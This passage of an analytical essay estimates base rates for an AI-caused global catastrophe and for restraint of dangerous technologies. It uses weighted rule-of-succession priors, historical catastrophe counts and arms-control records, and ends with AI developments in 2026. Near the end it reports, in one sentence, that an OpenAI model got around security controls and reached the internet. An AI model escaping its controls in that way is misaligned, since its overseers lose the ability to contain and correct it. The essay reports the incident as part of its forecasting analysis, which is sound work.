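Laplace's rule of succession, the oldest version, starts with every rate equally likely, which is Beta(1, 1). Zabell (1989) shows how it follows if the trials are independent, and also where it breaks down, for example when someone tags ravens from a finite population and never sees the same one twice. Freitas-Groff used Beta(0.5, 0.5), known as the Jeffreys prior, which leans a little more towards rates near 0 and 1. With no extinctions, k is 0 and the estimate reduces to the formula given earlier:

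0.5 / (n + 1) = 1 / (2n + 2)

He sorted threatening inventions into ten categories, which gives a base rate of 1/22, or 4.5%. When he counted them one by one, his lowest figure was 0.54%, which implies a list of about 91 inventions. A list of 99 would give exactly 0.5%.

Narrowing the class from 99 inventions to the ten most frightening raises the estimate ninefold because there are fewer cases to lower it from the prior's 50%. The increase doesn't mean those ten are more dangerous, since none of the 99 caused extinction.

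Short lists are also compatible with high rates. If the true chance of extinction per invention were 37%, ten inventions would still all turn out harmless 1% of the time, since 0.63 to the power of ten is about 0.01. For a list of 91, a 5% chance per invention gives the same result. Freitas-Groff treats 37% and 5% as upper bounds. He thinks even the averages may be too high, because they start at 50% and leave out other evidence, such as humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years.

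### How often anything has killed a tenth of humanity

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, got around the lack of past cases by counting disasters from any cause. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, he combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. Seventeen events killed at least 1% of humanity in less than ten years: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven of them came after 1500, a rate of about 2% a year.

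Among larger events, likelihood falls in proportion to size, so an event that kills 10% of humanity is about a tenth as likely as one that kills 1%. That puts the chance of the larger event at 0.2% a year, or one every 500 years on average. The chance of at least one is about 5% over 25 years and about 14% by 2100.

The 0.2% depends on how fast the curve falls, which a handful of events can't establish. With the heavier tail that Cirillo and Taleb fitted to epidemics, the same 2% would imply about 0.5% a year for events that kill a tenth of humanity. The early records are also incomplete, and the last few decades have been unusually quiet. On Steinhardt's larger list, which includes events that killed 0.1% of humanity, famines fell from nine in the first half of the twentieth century to one in the second, and major wars fell from five to one. Steinhardt thinks better food production explains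 the drop in famines and American dominance explains the drop in wars, and he expects only the drop in famines to last.

These rates cover every cause, and new technology did not directly cause any of the worst events. Steinhardt therefore thinks a new technology alone should not move a forecast far from 0.2%. The forecast should move further if the technology has something in common with whatever drove past disasters. He thinks AI does, because it can copy itself like a pathogen and might coordinate in larger groups than an army. For the next 25 years, he starts with 5%, which comes from a count, and adds 10 percentage points for AI based on his own judgement.

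Steinhardt compares AI with past cases by how they caused harm, which a ceiling score would not capture. An asteroid and a pathogen might have the same ceiling, but only the pathogen can spread. A forecaster who shares his view should score self-replication as a separate attribute and include it when measuring the distance between cases.

### A worked example with ten technologies

The following illustrative example scores ten technologies on their ceilings alone, using round numbers. The scores for the two anchors lie within the ranges given earlier, though the biological score assumes some of the disputed steps. Each technology's weight is e^(−d), where d is the gap between its score and AI's.

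| Technology | Ceiling score | Weight if AI scores 9.5 | Weight if AI scores 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 9.5 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| Biological weapons | 9.0 | 0.607 | 0.007 |
| Chemical weapons | 5.0 | 0.011 | 0.368 |
| Dams | 5.0 | 0.011 | 0.368 |
| Nuclear power | 4.5 | 0.007 | 0.607 |
| Industrial chemistry | 4.0 | 0.004 | 1.000 |
| Aviation | 3.5 | 0.002 | 0.607 |
| Shipping | 3.5 | 0.002 | 0.607 |
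| Railways | 3.0 | 0.002 | 0.368 |
| Electricity | 3.0 | 0.002 | 0.368 |
| Total | | 1.65 | 4.30 |

The beta rule works with weights if the total weight W replaces the number of cases. None of the ten has killed a tenth of humanity, so with the Jeffreys prior and AI at 9.5 the rate is:

0.5 / (1 + W) = 0.5 / 2.65 = 18.9%

An unweighted count of the same ten technologies gives 4.5%. The weighted rate, 18.9%, is about four times as high because the weights reduce the ten cases to the equivalent of fewer than two. Eight of the ten could never have killed a tenth of humanity, so the fact that they didn't should count for almost nothing. Dropping those eight raises the weighted rate only to 19.2%.

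If AI scores 4.0, its worst plausible event kills 10,000 people, and the chance of a global catastrophe is zero by definition. The formula would still give 0.5 / 5.30, or 9.4%, so the forecaster has to compare the score with T before using the formula.

The rule can also increase the rate without any new evidence that catastrophes are more likely. Raising AI's score from 9.5 to 9.9, for example, moves it away from both anchors and increases the rate to 23.8%. A technology unlike anything before it would have a total weight near zero and a rate near 50%, the average of the prior. That 50% is an assumption made before counting any technology, so it isn't evidence that unfamiliar technologies are dangerous.

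*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of extinction risk and economic growth, argues that AI risk has no historical precedents or even close analogies. The example partly supports this. Judged only by maximum plausible harm, AI has two close analogies, nuclear and biological weapons, but they provide so little evidence that the base rate depends mostly on the prior.

### How much comes from the prior

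*Limitations of Laplace's Rule of Succession* argues that the rule usually overstates the chance of unprecedented events because it starts by giving them even odds. The Jeffreys prior has the same fault. A forecaster can start with a lower probability, as in Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report on when people might build AI as capable as humans. The report replaces the even odds with a first-trial probability, which the forecaster chooses using common sense and relevant reference classes. The forecaster also chooses a number of "virtual successes", which determines how quickly the estimate responds to evidence, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-Informative Priors* explains. In the notation used here, a is the number of virtual successes, and a / (a + b) is the first-trial probability.

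Four priors give these results for the example with AI at 9.5:

| Prior | Before any cases | After the ten technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), Laplace | 50% | 27.4% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), Jeffreys | 50% | 18.9% |
| Beta(1, 19) | 5% | 4.6% |
| Beta(0.05, 0.95) | 5% | 1.9% |

The second and fourth rows use the same technologies, scores and weights, but one result is exactly ten times the other because its starting rate is ten times higher. The evidence lowers both starting rates by the same factor, about 2.6. The third and fourth rows both start at 5%, but the third hardly changes because it represents a firm belief in a rate near 5%, while the fourth represents a loosely held one.

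A 50% prior that a new technology will kill a tenth of humanity is hard to defend, and most people would choose a lower one. But they have no record from which to estimate how much lower it should be. The forecaster should therefore show her result with at least two priors, and anyone who reads a single figure such as 18.9% should ask which prior it came from.

### Entering the ceiling as uncertain

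So far, AI's ceiling has been either 9.5 or 4.0. A forecaster who is unsure can split the question in two:

P(catastrophe) = P(ceiling is at least T) × P(catastrophe, given a ceiling of at least T)

The first term is how strongly she believes that AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The second is the rate from the worked example. If the ceiling is below T, the probability is zero, so that case adds nothing. Beliefs of 5%, 30% and 90% represent a sceptic, someone undecided and someone convinced.

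| Belief that AI's ceiling reaches T | Jeffreys prior (rate 18.9%) | Beta(0.05, 0.95) (rate 1.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 17% | 1.7% |

The Jeffreys prior keeps the estimate above zero for the sceptic and below 100% for the convinced person. With it, the expert survey's range of 9% to 77% would give 1.7% to 14.5%.

The choice of prior matters about as much here as the dispute over the ceiling. Someone who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe gets 0.9% with the Jeffreys prior, while someone convinced that it could gets 1.7% with the lower prior. These two forecasts are closer to each other than either is to the forecast of someone who holds the same view but uses the other prior.

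*Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* proposes a similar idea for processes that may never or always produce the outcome: a prior with a lump of probability at exactly 0 and another at exactly 1. After 12 identical results in a row, Laplace's rule gives a 93% chance that the next one will match, and the new prior gives about 98%. According to the paper, the choice of prior matters when there are fewer than 15 cases, and the two priors give the same answer only with more than 1,000. The choice therefore matters in the worked example, which has the equivalent of 1.65 cases. A doubt about AI's ceiling works like the lump at 0, except that the forecaster can base the size of the doubt on the pathways.

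The ceilings of the past cases are also disputed, so these cases need the same treatment. Without the disputed steps, nuclear weapons score 8.6 and biological weapons 6.6, and neither reaches T. If those scores are right, neither weapon could have caused a global catastrophe, so their record is no evidence about technologies that could. A forecaster who rejects every disputed step for the two weapons but accepts them for AI has no relevant past cases, only her prior. But the formula would give her 33%, because it still gives the weapons some weight.

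### Events that kill a thousand people

For smaller disasters the record is no longer empty. Five of the ten technologies have plainly had an event that killed at least 1,000 people: nuclear weapons at Hiroshima, chemical weapons at Halabja in Iraq in 1988, dams at Banqiao in China in 1975, industrial chemistry at Bhopal in India in 1984, and shipping with the loss of the ferry *Doña Paz* in 1987. Counting those five, the Jeffreys prior gives:

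- AI at 9.5: (0.5 + 1.03) / 2.65 = 57.7%
- AI at 4.0: (0.5 + 2.35) / 5.30 = 53.7%

The two coders could hardly disagree more about AI's worst case, but their forecasts are four points apart.

The count of five is too low under the rules used here, because it omits the outbreak that followed a Japanese biological attack and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Adding both raises the figures to 80.7% and 65.3%. Nearly all of the first increase comes from the biological case, which has more than a third of the total weight when AI scores 9.5. The judgement about whether to count that one wartime outbreak changes the first forecast by 23 points, more than changing AI's score does in either version.

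The gap between the coders is still modest compared with the one for global catastrophe, where a score of 4.0 gives zero and a score of 9.5 gives 18.9%. An insurer or a regulator who is preparing for accidents that kill thousands can mostly leave the argument about extinction aside. (Even this gap is partly built in, as the previous section warned, because a technology with a low ceiling has less chance of killing 1,000 people in the first place.)

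### Distances, years and regressions

The e^(−d) rule, one of many possible weighting rules, gives an 18.9% chance of a global catastrophe with AI at 9.5. Halving d before the calculation makes the weights fall more slowly and lowers the chance to 15.1%, while doubling d raises it to 21.1%. The slower rule 1/(1 + d) gives 12.8%. The extremes are 4.5%, where all ten cases count fully, and 25%, where only nuclear weapons count. The choice of rule matters less than the choice of prior, and the low end of the range relies on counting railways and power lines, which have never caused a global catastrophe.

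The estimate also depends on what counts as a case. The 18.9% figure treats a technology's entire history as one trial, so it doesn't cover a specific period. Treating each year as a trial gives a probability for a chosen number of years. Nuclear weapons have gone 81 years without killing a tenth of humanity, and biological weapons have gone 111 if the count starts in 1915. Weighted by 1 and 0.607, these add up to about 148 years. The Jeffreys prior then gives a probability of about 0.33% for the next year, 3.2% for the next ten and 18% for the next 75. The 75-year figure is close to 18.9% because the past cases have lasted roughly that long. The yearly figure is also not far from Steinhardt's 0.2%, although it would be ten times smaller with the prior Beta(0.05, 0.95).

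The estimate also depends on how long a trial lasts. The Jeffreys prior gives the first trial a 50% chance, so if a trial is a day, a new technology has even odds of causing a catastrophe on its first day. A discussion of the Coefficient Giving report, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors for AI Timelines*, raises the same problem for Laplace's rule, whose predictions for the early years differ greatly depending on whether a trial lasts a day, a year or thirty years. Epoch AI's *A Time-Invariant Version of Laplace's Rule* offers a correction. The problem is small after a century of data but serious for AI, which has a much shorter record. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gives about four years without a global catastrophe, and the Jeffreys rule then gives a 10% chance of one next year.

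Years also aren't equivalent, because a model from 2026 can do far more than one from 2022. Four years without a catastrophe from weaker systems are therefore limited evidence about the fifth. Steinhardt considers whether economic growth would be a better measure of time than calendar years. World output has doubled as many times since 1900 as in the nineteen centuries before. If catastrophes kept pace with growth, they should have become much more frequent, and he doesn't see that in his data.

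There are no global catastrophes to fit a regression to, but one can be fitted to events that kill 1,000 people. With the original count of five, a logistic regression, the standard kind for yes-or-no outcomes, gives a 68% chance of such an event if AI scores 9.5 and 46% if it scores 4.0. This apparent effect is larger than the one the weighted method found, but it is very uncertain. The 95% range around the 68% runs from about 10% to 98%, and the data are almost as consistent with higher-ceiling technologies being less likely to have killed 1,000 people as with their being more likely.

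## Turning the score into a base rate for restraint

Restraint, unlike global catastrophe, has historical precedents, so a forecaster can check whether people restrained more destructive technologies more often. She has to check four kinds of restraint separately, because a state can decline to build a weapon, give up one it has, keep it from spreading, or own it without using it.

### Nuclear weapons

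In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control all dangerous atomic work, and the United States would give up its bombs once the authority was running. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and it refused to give up its veto over punishing violators. States could not agree on the plan, even though only one country had the bomb and everyone had seen what it did to Hiroshima. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

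Efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading went better. Scharre and Lamberth write in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, many people expected 25 to 30 states to have nuclear weapons within a few decades. Nine have them today. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, adds in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that governments began or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. But Scharre and Lamberth think the treaty worked so well because nuclear weapons are hard to build. A similar agreement on missiles and drones has struggled as more countries learned to make drones. The difficulty of building nuclear weapons may therefore explain their slow spread better than the maximum harm they could do.

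No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a later version of their argument, Lamberth and Scharre say that armies hold back mainly because they fear retaliation in kind. They cite a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. A more destructive weapon makes retaliation more frightening, so a high maximum harm probably has its clearest effect on whether a weapon is used, but only if the enemy can retaliate, which Japan could not do in 1945.

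States with nuclear weapons have limited their arsenals but seldom given them up. South Africa is the only country to have built its own bombs and then dismantled them. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, agreed to a series of limits starting in 1972. The last of these, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) says this left the two largest arsenals without a formal monitoring framework for the first time in decades.

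### Biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. The United States had already renounced its own in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little further use for biological ones. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted this in 1992.

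The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Negotiators later tried to add a verification protocol, but major powers blocked it in 2001, as Wan and colleagues note.

A coder has to decide whether this counts as restraint. Most states seem to have kept their promise, so counting states equally gives a high rate. Weighting states by programme size gives a much lower rate, because the state with the largest programme broke its promise and enlarged the programme.

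### Strong restraint under a low ceiling

The ceiling alone doesn't seem to determine restraint, because states have also banned weapons that could do only modest harm. In 1995, they prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently. Such a weapon need not kill anyone, so it would score very low on a scale of deaths. Scharre and Lamberth count the ban as a success, though they admit it isn't obvious why blinding a soldier is worse than killing him. Armies also gave up little, because they can still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily.

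AI Impacts, which ran the surveys of AI researchers, looked for civilian examples. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that staff have investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials.

Geoengineering here means cooling the planet, for instance by spraying particles that reflect sunlight into the upper atmosphere. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, it might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much. Climate scientists and campaigners have prevented even small experiments. Opponents say that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but showing that would require experiments. Its maximum plausible harm is also in dispute because the experiments haven't been done.

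Nuclear power has a much lower ceiling, 3.5 to 5.0 in the old dispute over reactors. Italy banned it anyway, and American safety rules raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold, while France kept building. The ceiling is lower still for challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, putting only the volunteers at risk. Such trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until several vaccines had passed conventional trials. AI Impacts suggests that regulators get blamed when they approve something that goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well.

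AI Impacts says of its own cases that society would have gained a great deal from faster vaccines or more reactors, but that it is unclear how much of that gain any one company could have kept. If the people who held back had little to gain, their restraint is weaker evidence of how people behave when the temptation is strong.

### What makes arms control succeed

Scharre and Lamberth divide the causes of successful arms control into desirability and feasibility. A state finds arms control desirable when a weapon's perceived horribleness outweighs its military value. Horribleness covers cruel injuries, harm to civilians and threats to political or military stability. Arms control is feasible when the rule is clear, armies can obey it in practice, each side can tell whether the other is obeying, and few states have to agree.

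These conditions explain some odd results. In 1899 governments banned shells that spread poison gas, but they didn't mention canisters, which Germany used to release chlorine at Ypres in 1915. Maritime law required submarines to surface and warn merchant ships before sinking them, which exposed the submarines to gunfire, so the rule collapsed. By contrast, a ban on gas in any form is easy to understand. In the Second World War the main powers mostly kept gas off the battlefield, although Germany used it on victims who could not retaliate in kind.

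The ceiling belongs mainly on the desirability side of this model. It has little bearing on whether an inspector can find a hidden laboratory.

### A count of 44 attempts

Scharre and Lamberth list 44 historical attempts at arms control and rate how well each worked. The table below sorts them by whether they restricted nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, the usual mass-casualty weapons. Restraint counts as lasting if Scharre and Lamberth call it successful, or largely or generally so, and describe no collapse. The table excludes three ancient Indian bans because nobody knows whether they worked. It also reclassifies the limits on nuclear arsenals from success to "ended" because New START has expired.

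| Result | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Other weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting | 10: nuclear tests, weapons in space, nuclear-free zones, non-proliferation, the seabed, neutron bombs, the 1925 gas and germ protocol, the biological convention, the chemical convention, chemical and biological exports | 14: Japanese firearms, poisoned bullets, expanding bullets, poison, weapons that cause needless injury, saw-backed bayonets, Antarctica, the Moon, environmental warfare, anti-satellite weapons, undetectable fragments, blinding lasers, land mines (1997), cluster munitions |
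| Partial | 0 | 4: exploding bullets, incendiary weapons, missile exports, conventional arms exports |
| Failed or ended | 2: gas shells (1899), nuclear arsenal limits | 11: crossbows, English firearms, explosives from balloons, bombing of undefended cities, a submarine ban, rules for submarines, navy sizes, missile defences, land mines (1980), intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe |
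| Share lasting | 10 of 12 (83%) | 14 of 29 (48%) |

On this count, restraint lasted much more often for mass-casualty weapons. If the 41 attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. But they aren't independent, because seven of the twelve in the first column concern nuclear weapons and diplomats build new treaties on old ones.

The gap also depends on three judgement calls. A coder could move the treaties on intermediate-range missiles, missile defences and missile exports to the first column, because nuclear weapons were the reason for them. The coder could also exclude the bans on weapons in space, on the seabed, in Antarctica, on the Moon and in nuclear-free zones, because few states wanted to put weapons there, and could count the biological convention as a failure because of the Soviet programme. Making all three changes gives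 6 of 12 for mass-casualty weapons and 12 of 24 for the rest, which is 50% for each group.

Some of the other choices are debatable too. Japan's limits on firearms count as lasting because they held for about 250 years. The bans on land mines and cluster munitions count even though the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty.

None of the ten successes in the first column required a state to give up a nuclear arsenal, and only the biological and chemical conventions required states to destroy weapons they already had. The 83% therefore mostly reflects restraint in testing, placing and spreading weapons, and is not the chance that governments will give up a very destructive technology.

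### Why the ceiling predicts poorly by itself

Weapons that could do more harm are more frightening and often more useful. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, as Scharre and Lamberth point out, but states keep them because nothing else gives the same power over an enemy. Biological weapons could do almost as much harm as nuclear ones, but most states gave them up because germs act slowly and are hard to aim.

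The two effects can cancel out in a regression. In simplified form, with numbers for fear and military value:

log-odds of restraint = a + f × fear − m × military value

Suppose each extra point on the ceiling adds one unit of fear and k units of military value. The slope on the ceiling alone is then f − mk, which can be positive, negative or zero. To separate the effects of fear and military value, the forecaster has to score military value as its own attribute. In one of Maas's cases, extra destructive power would have added little military value. Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and the United States never built it.

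Decision-makers also act on the maximum harm they perceive, which may be far from the true maximum. Governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty more than a decade before anyone calculated that nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter. Biologists paused their work on recombinant DNA in 1974 over a danger that later tests did not confirm. Chlorofluorocarbons seemed safe for decades, and governments agreed to cut production only in 1987.

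The forecaster needs her best estimate of AI's maximum plausible harm to set the base rate of catastrophe, but to set the base rate of restraint she needs to know what governments and companies believe that maximum to be. She may score AI at 9.9 and still expect little restraint if the people in charge would score it at 4. If she uses a single score for both base rates, she assumes that they agree with her.

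The ceiling also doesn't explain changes over time. Wan and colleagues analysed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, though nuclear weapons were about as destructive in 2005 as in 1995. Wan and colleagues blame the loss of trust between rivals. Their analysis came out of a two-day research event, and their categories may need checking. For example, they include the strategic arms talks of the 1970s in the era of independent inspection, whereas Scharre and Lamberth say each side relied on its own satellites.

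### The cases that nobody listed

Scharre and Lamberth's table leaves out weapons that nobody tried to restrict, so its shares are success rates for attempts. They stress that arms control is the exception and that states usually compete without it. Adding one weapon that nobody tried to restrict for each of the 29 attempts in the second column would lower the share with lasting restraint from 48% to 24%. The first column would hardly change, because people have tried to restrict every kind of mass-casualty weapon. The omission may therefore hide part of the ceiling's effect, which is that a higher ceiling makes people more likely to attempt restrictions.

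Maas argues that we also forget many successful cases of restraint, because a weapon cancelled at the design stage is harder to remember than one that was built. Historians may then assume that the cancelled weapon would never have worked, even when officials dropped it because of its risks. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay or restraint, including radiological "death dust", weather weapons and a planned Soviet internet.

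Maas says that many of his cases need further analysis, and their causes vary widely. Fear of harm explains some, but governments abandoned other technologies because of cost, rivalry between officials or a change of regime. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Counting the sawmills as restraint would raise the base rate without helping a forecaster predict how people respond to danger. Because Maas looked for cases of restraint, his list also can't show how often restraint occurs.

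### What AI's score does to each kind of restraint

The illustration below reuses the ten technologies, similarity weights and Jeffreys prior from the catastrophe example. The estimate is (0.5 + r) / (1 + W), where r is the total weight of the technologies that people restrained and W is the total weight of all ten.

| Kind of restraint | Restrained technologies | AI scored 9.5 | AI scored 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
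| Building: nobody built it | None | 18.9% | 9.4% |
| Possessing: most holders gave it up | Biological and chemical weapons | 42.2% | 16.5% |
| Spreading: most states never acquired it, or gave it up | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | 80.0% | 16.6% |
| Using: holders now mostly leave it unused | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | 80.0% | 16.6% |

Scoring AI beside nuclear weapons raises the estimated base rate of restraint most for spreading and using a technology. But the figures for building one come entirely from the prior, because all ten technologies on the list have been built. Adding Teller's unbuilt bomb, with a ceiling of 9.5, would raise the first of those figures from 18.9% to 41.1%.

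Other coding choices affect the estimates just as much. If biological weapons don't count as given up, because of the Soviet programme, the estimate for restraint in possession falls from 42.2% to 19.3% with AI scored at 9.5, and the ceiling then makes almost no difference. If nuclear power counts as restrained in use, because Italy banned it and Germany decided to close its plants, the low-score estimate for restraint in use rises from 16.6% to 28.0%.

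Even a well-coded 80% would be hard to apply to AI. A nuclear missile deters an enemy while it sits in its silo, so its owner gives up little by not firing it. An AI model earns money and does useful work only when people run it, so an AI company would give up far more by not using its model than a nuclear power does by not firing its missiles.

AI also spreads differently from nuclear weapons, because bomb material is hard to make and inspectors can look for it, while anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them. Scharre and Lamberth compare AI with electricity and think a general ban on military AI is infeasible, because "no AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas". They see better prospects for narrow rules on particular military uses. Maas adds that AI is profitable at every stage of development, whereas several abandoned technologies offered no profit until the end.

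Restraint as successful as that on nuclear weapons might also fall short. AI Impacts notes that the risks from most past technologies grew with the number of units, so two reactors are about twice as worrying as one. If a single AI system could cause a global disaster, even one owner would be too many, and nine states have nuclear weapons. The forecaster therefore has to specify how much restraint she predicts, as well as which kind.

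### AI's record in 2026

Two leading companies slowed some of their work in 2026. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the most expensive stage of making a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, says no incident prompted the delay.

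Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the field before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller experiments continue during the delay. Both companies have also kept releasing frontier models since September, according to a Bulgarian news article, *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

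Companies that take these steps can lose ground to competitors. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If the lead is three months, a six-week delay uses up half of it. OpenAI also says that its September pause hurt it competitively, according to the Chinese outlet Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). It says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control to build it.

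Amodei's reasons for slowing AI development and for continuing it both come from AI's power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that building AI too fast is reckless but that not building it may leave it to authoritarian states. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that in November he called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". This is the conflict between horribleness and military value in Scharre and Lamberth's model, and a higher ceiling on AI's plausible harm would strengthen both sides.

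Critics doubt that companies can restrain themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the standard that Anthropic wants others to match woefully inadequate. These steps could still count as restraint if the motive were self-interested. Scharre and Lamberth describe several export agreements as security cartels, whose members want to keep an advantage. But a coder should be slow to attribute a delay to AI's maximum plausible harm when the company also had commercial reasons to support it.

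Governments did less. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Four days earlier the United States had announced a dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). As reported, neither agreement caps what anyone may build. This is a bigger problem than the accord's voluntary status, because Scharre and Lamberth find that legal force has little bearing on whether arms control works. Two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, have proposed a bill to ban superintelligence.

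Armies have shown little restraint in using AI. Wan and colleagues describe an American missile strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, killing 168 people according to Iranian authorities. They cite a Military Times investigation that found the likely cause was out-of-date information in Maven, an AI targeting system the Pentagon uses.

By early December, AI's record therefore showed only short delays in building and no clear case of lasting restraint of any kind. For spreading and using, that looks closer to the low-score column's 17% than the high-score column's 80%. This doesn't show that AI's true ceiling is low, since people may underestimate the danger or find AI too profitable to hold back. It is also early, as ChatGPT had been public for four years in November 2026. At the end of 1949, four years after Hiroshima, a coder would have recorded a failed plan for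 international control and a second nuclear power, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty was still two decades away.
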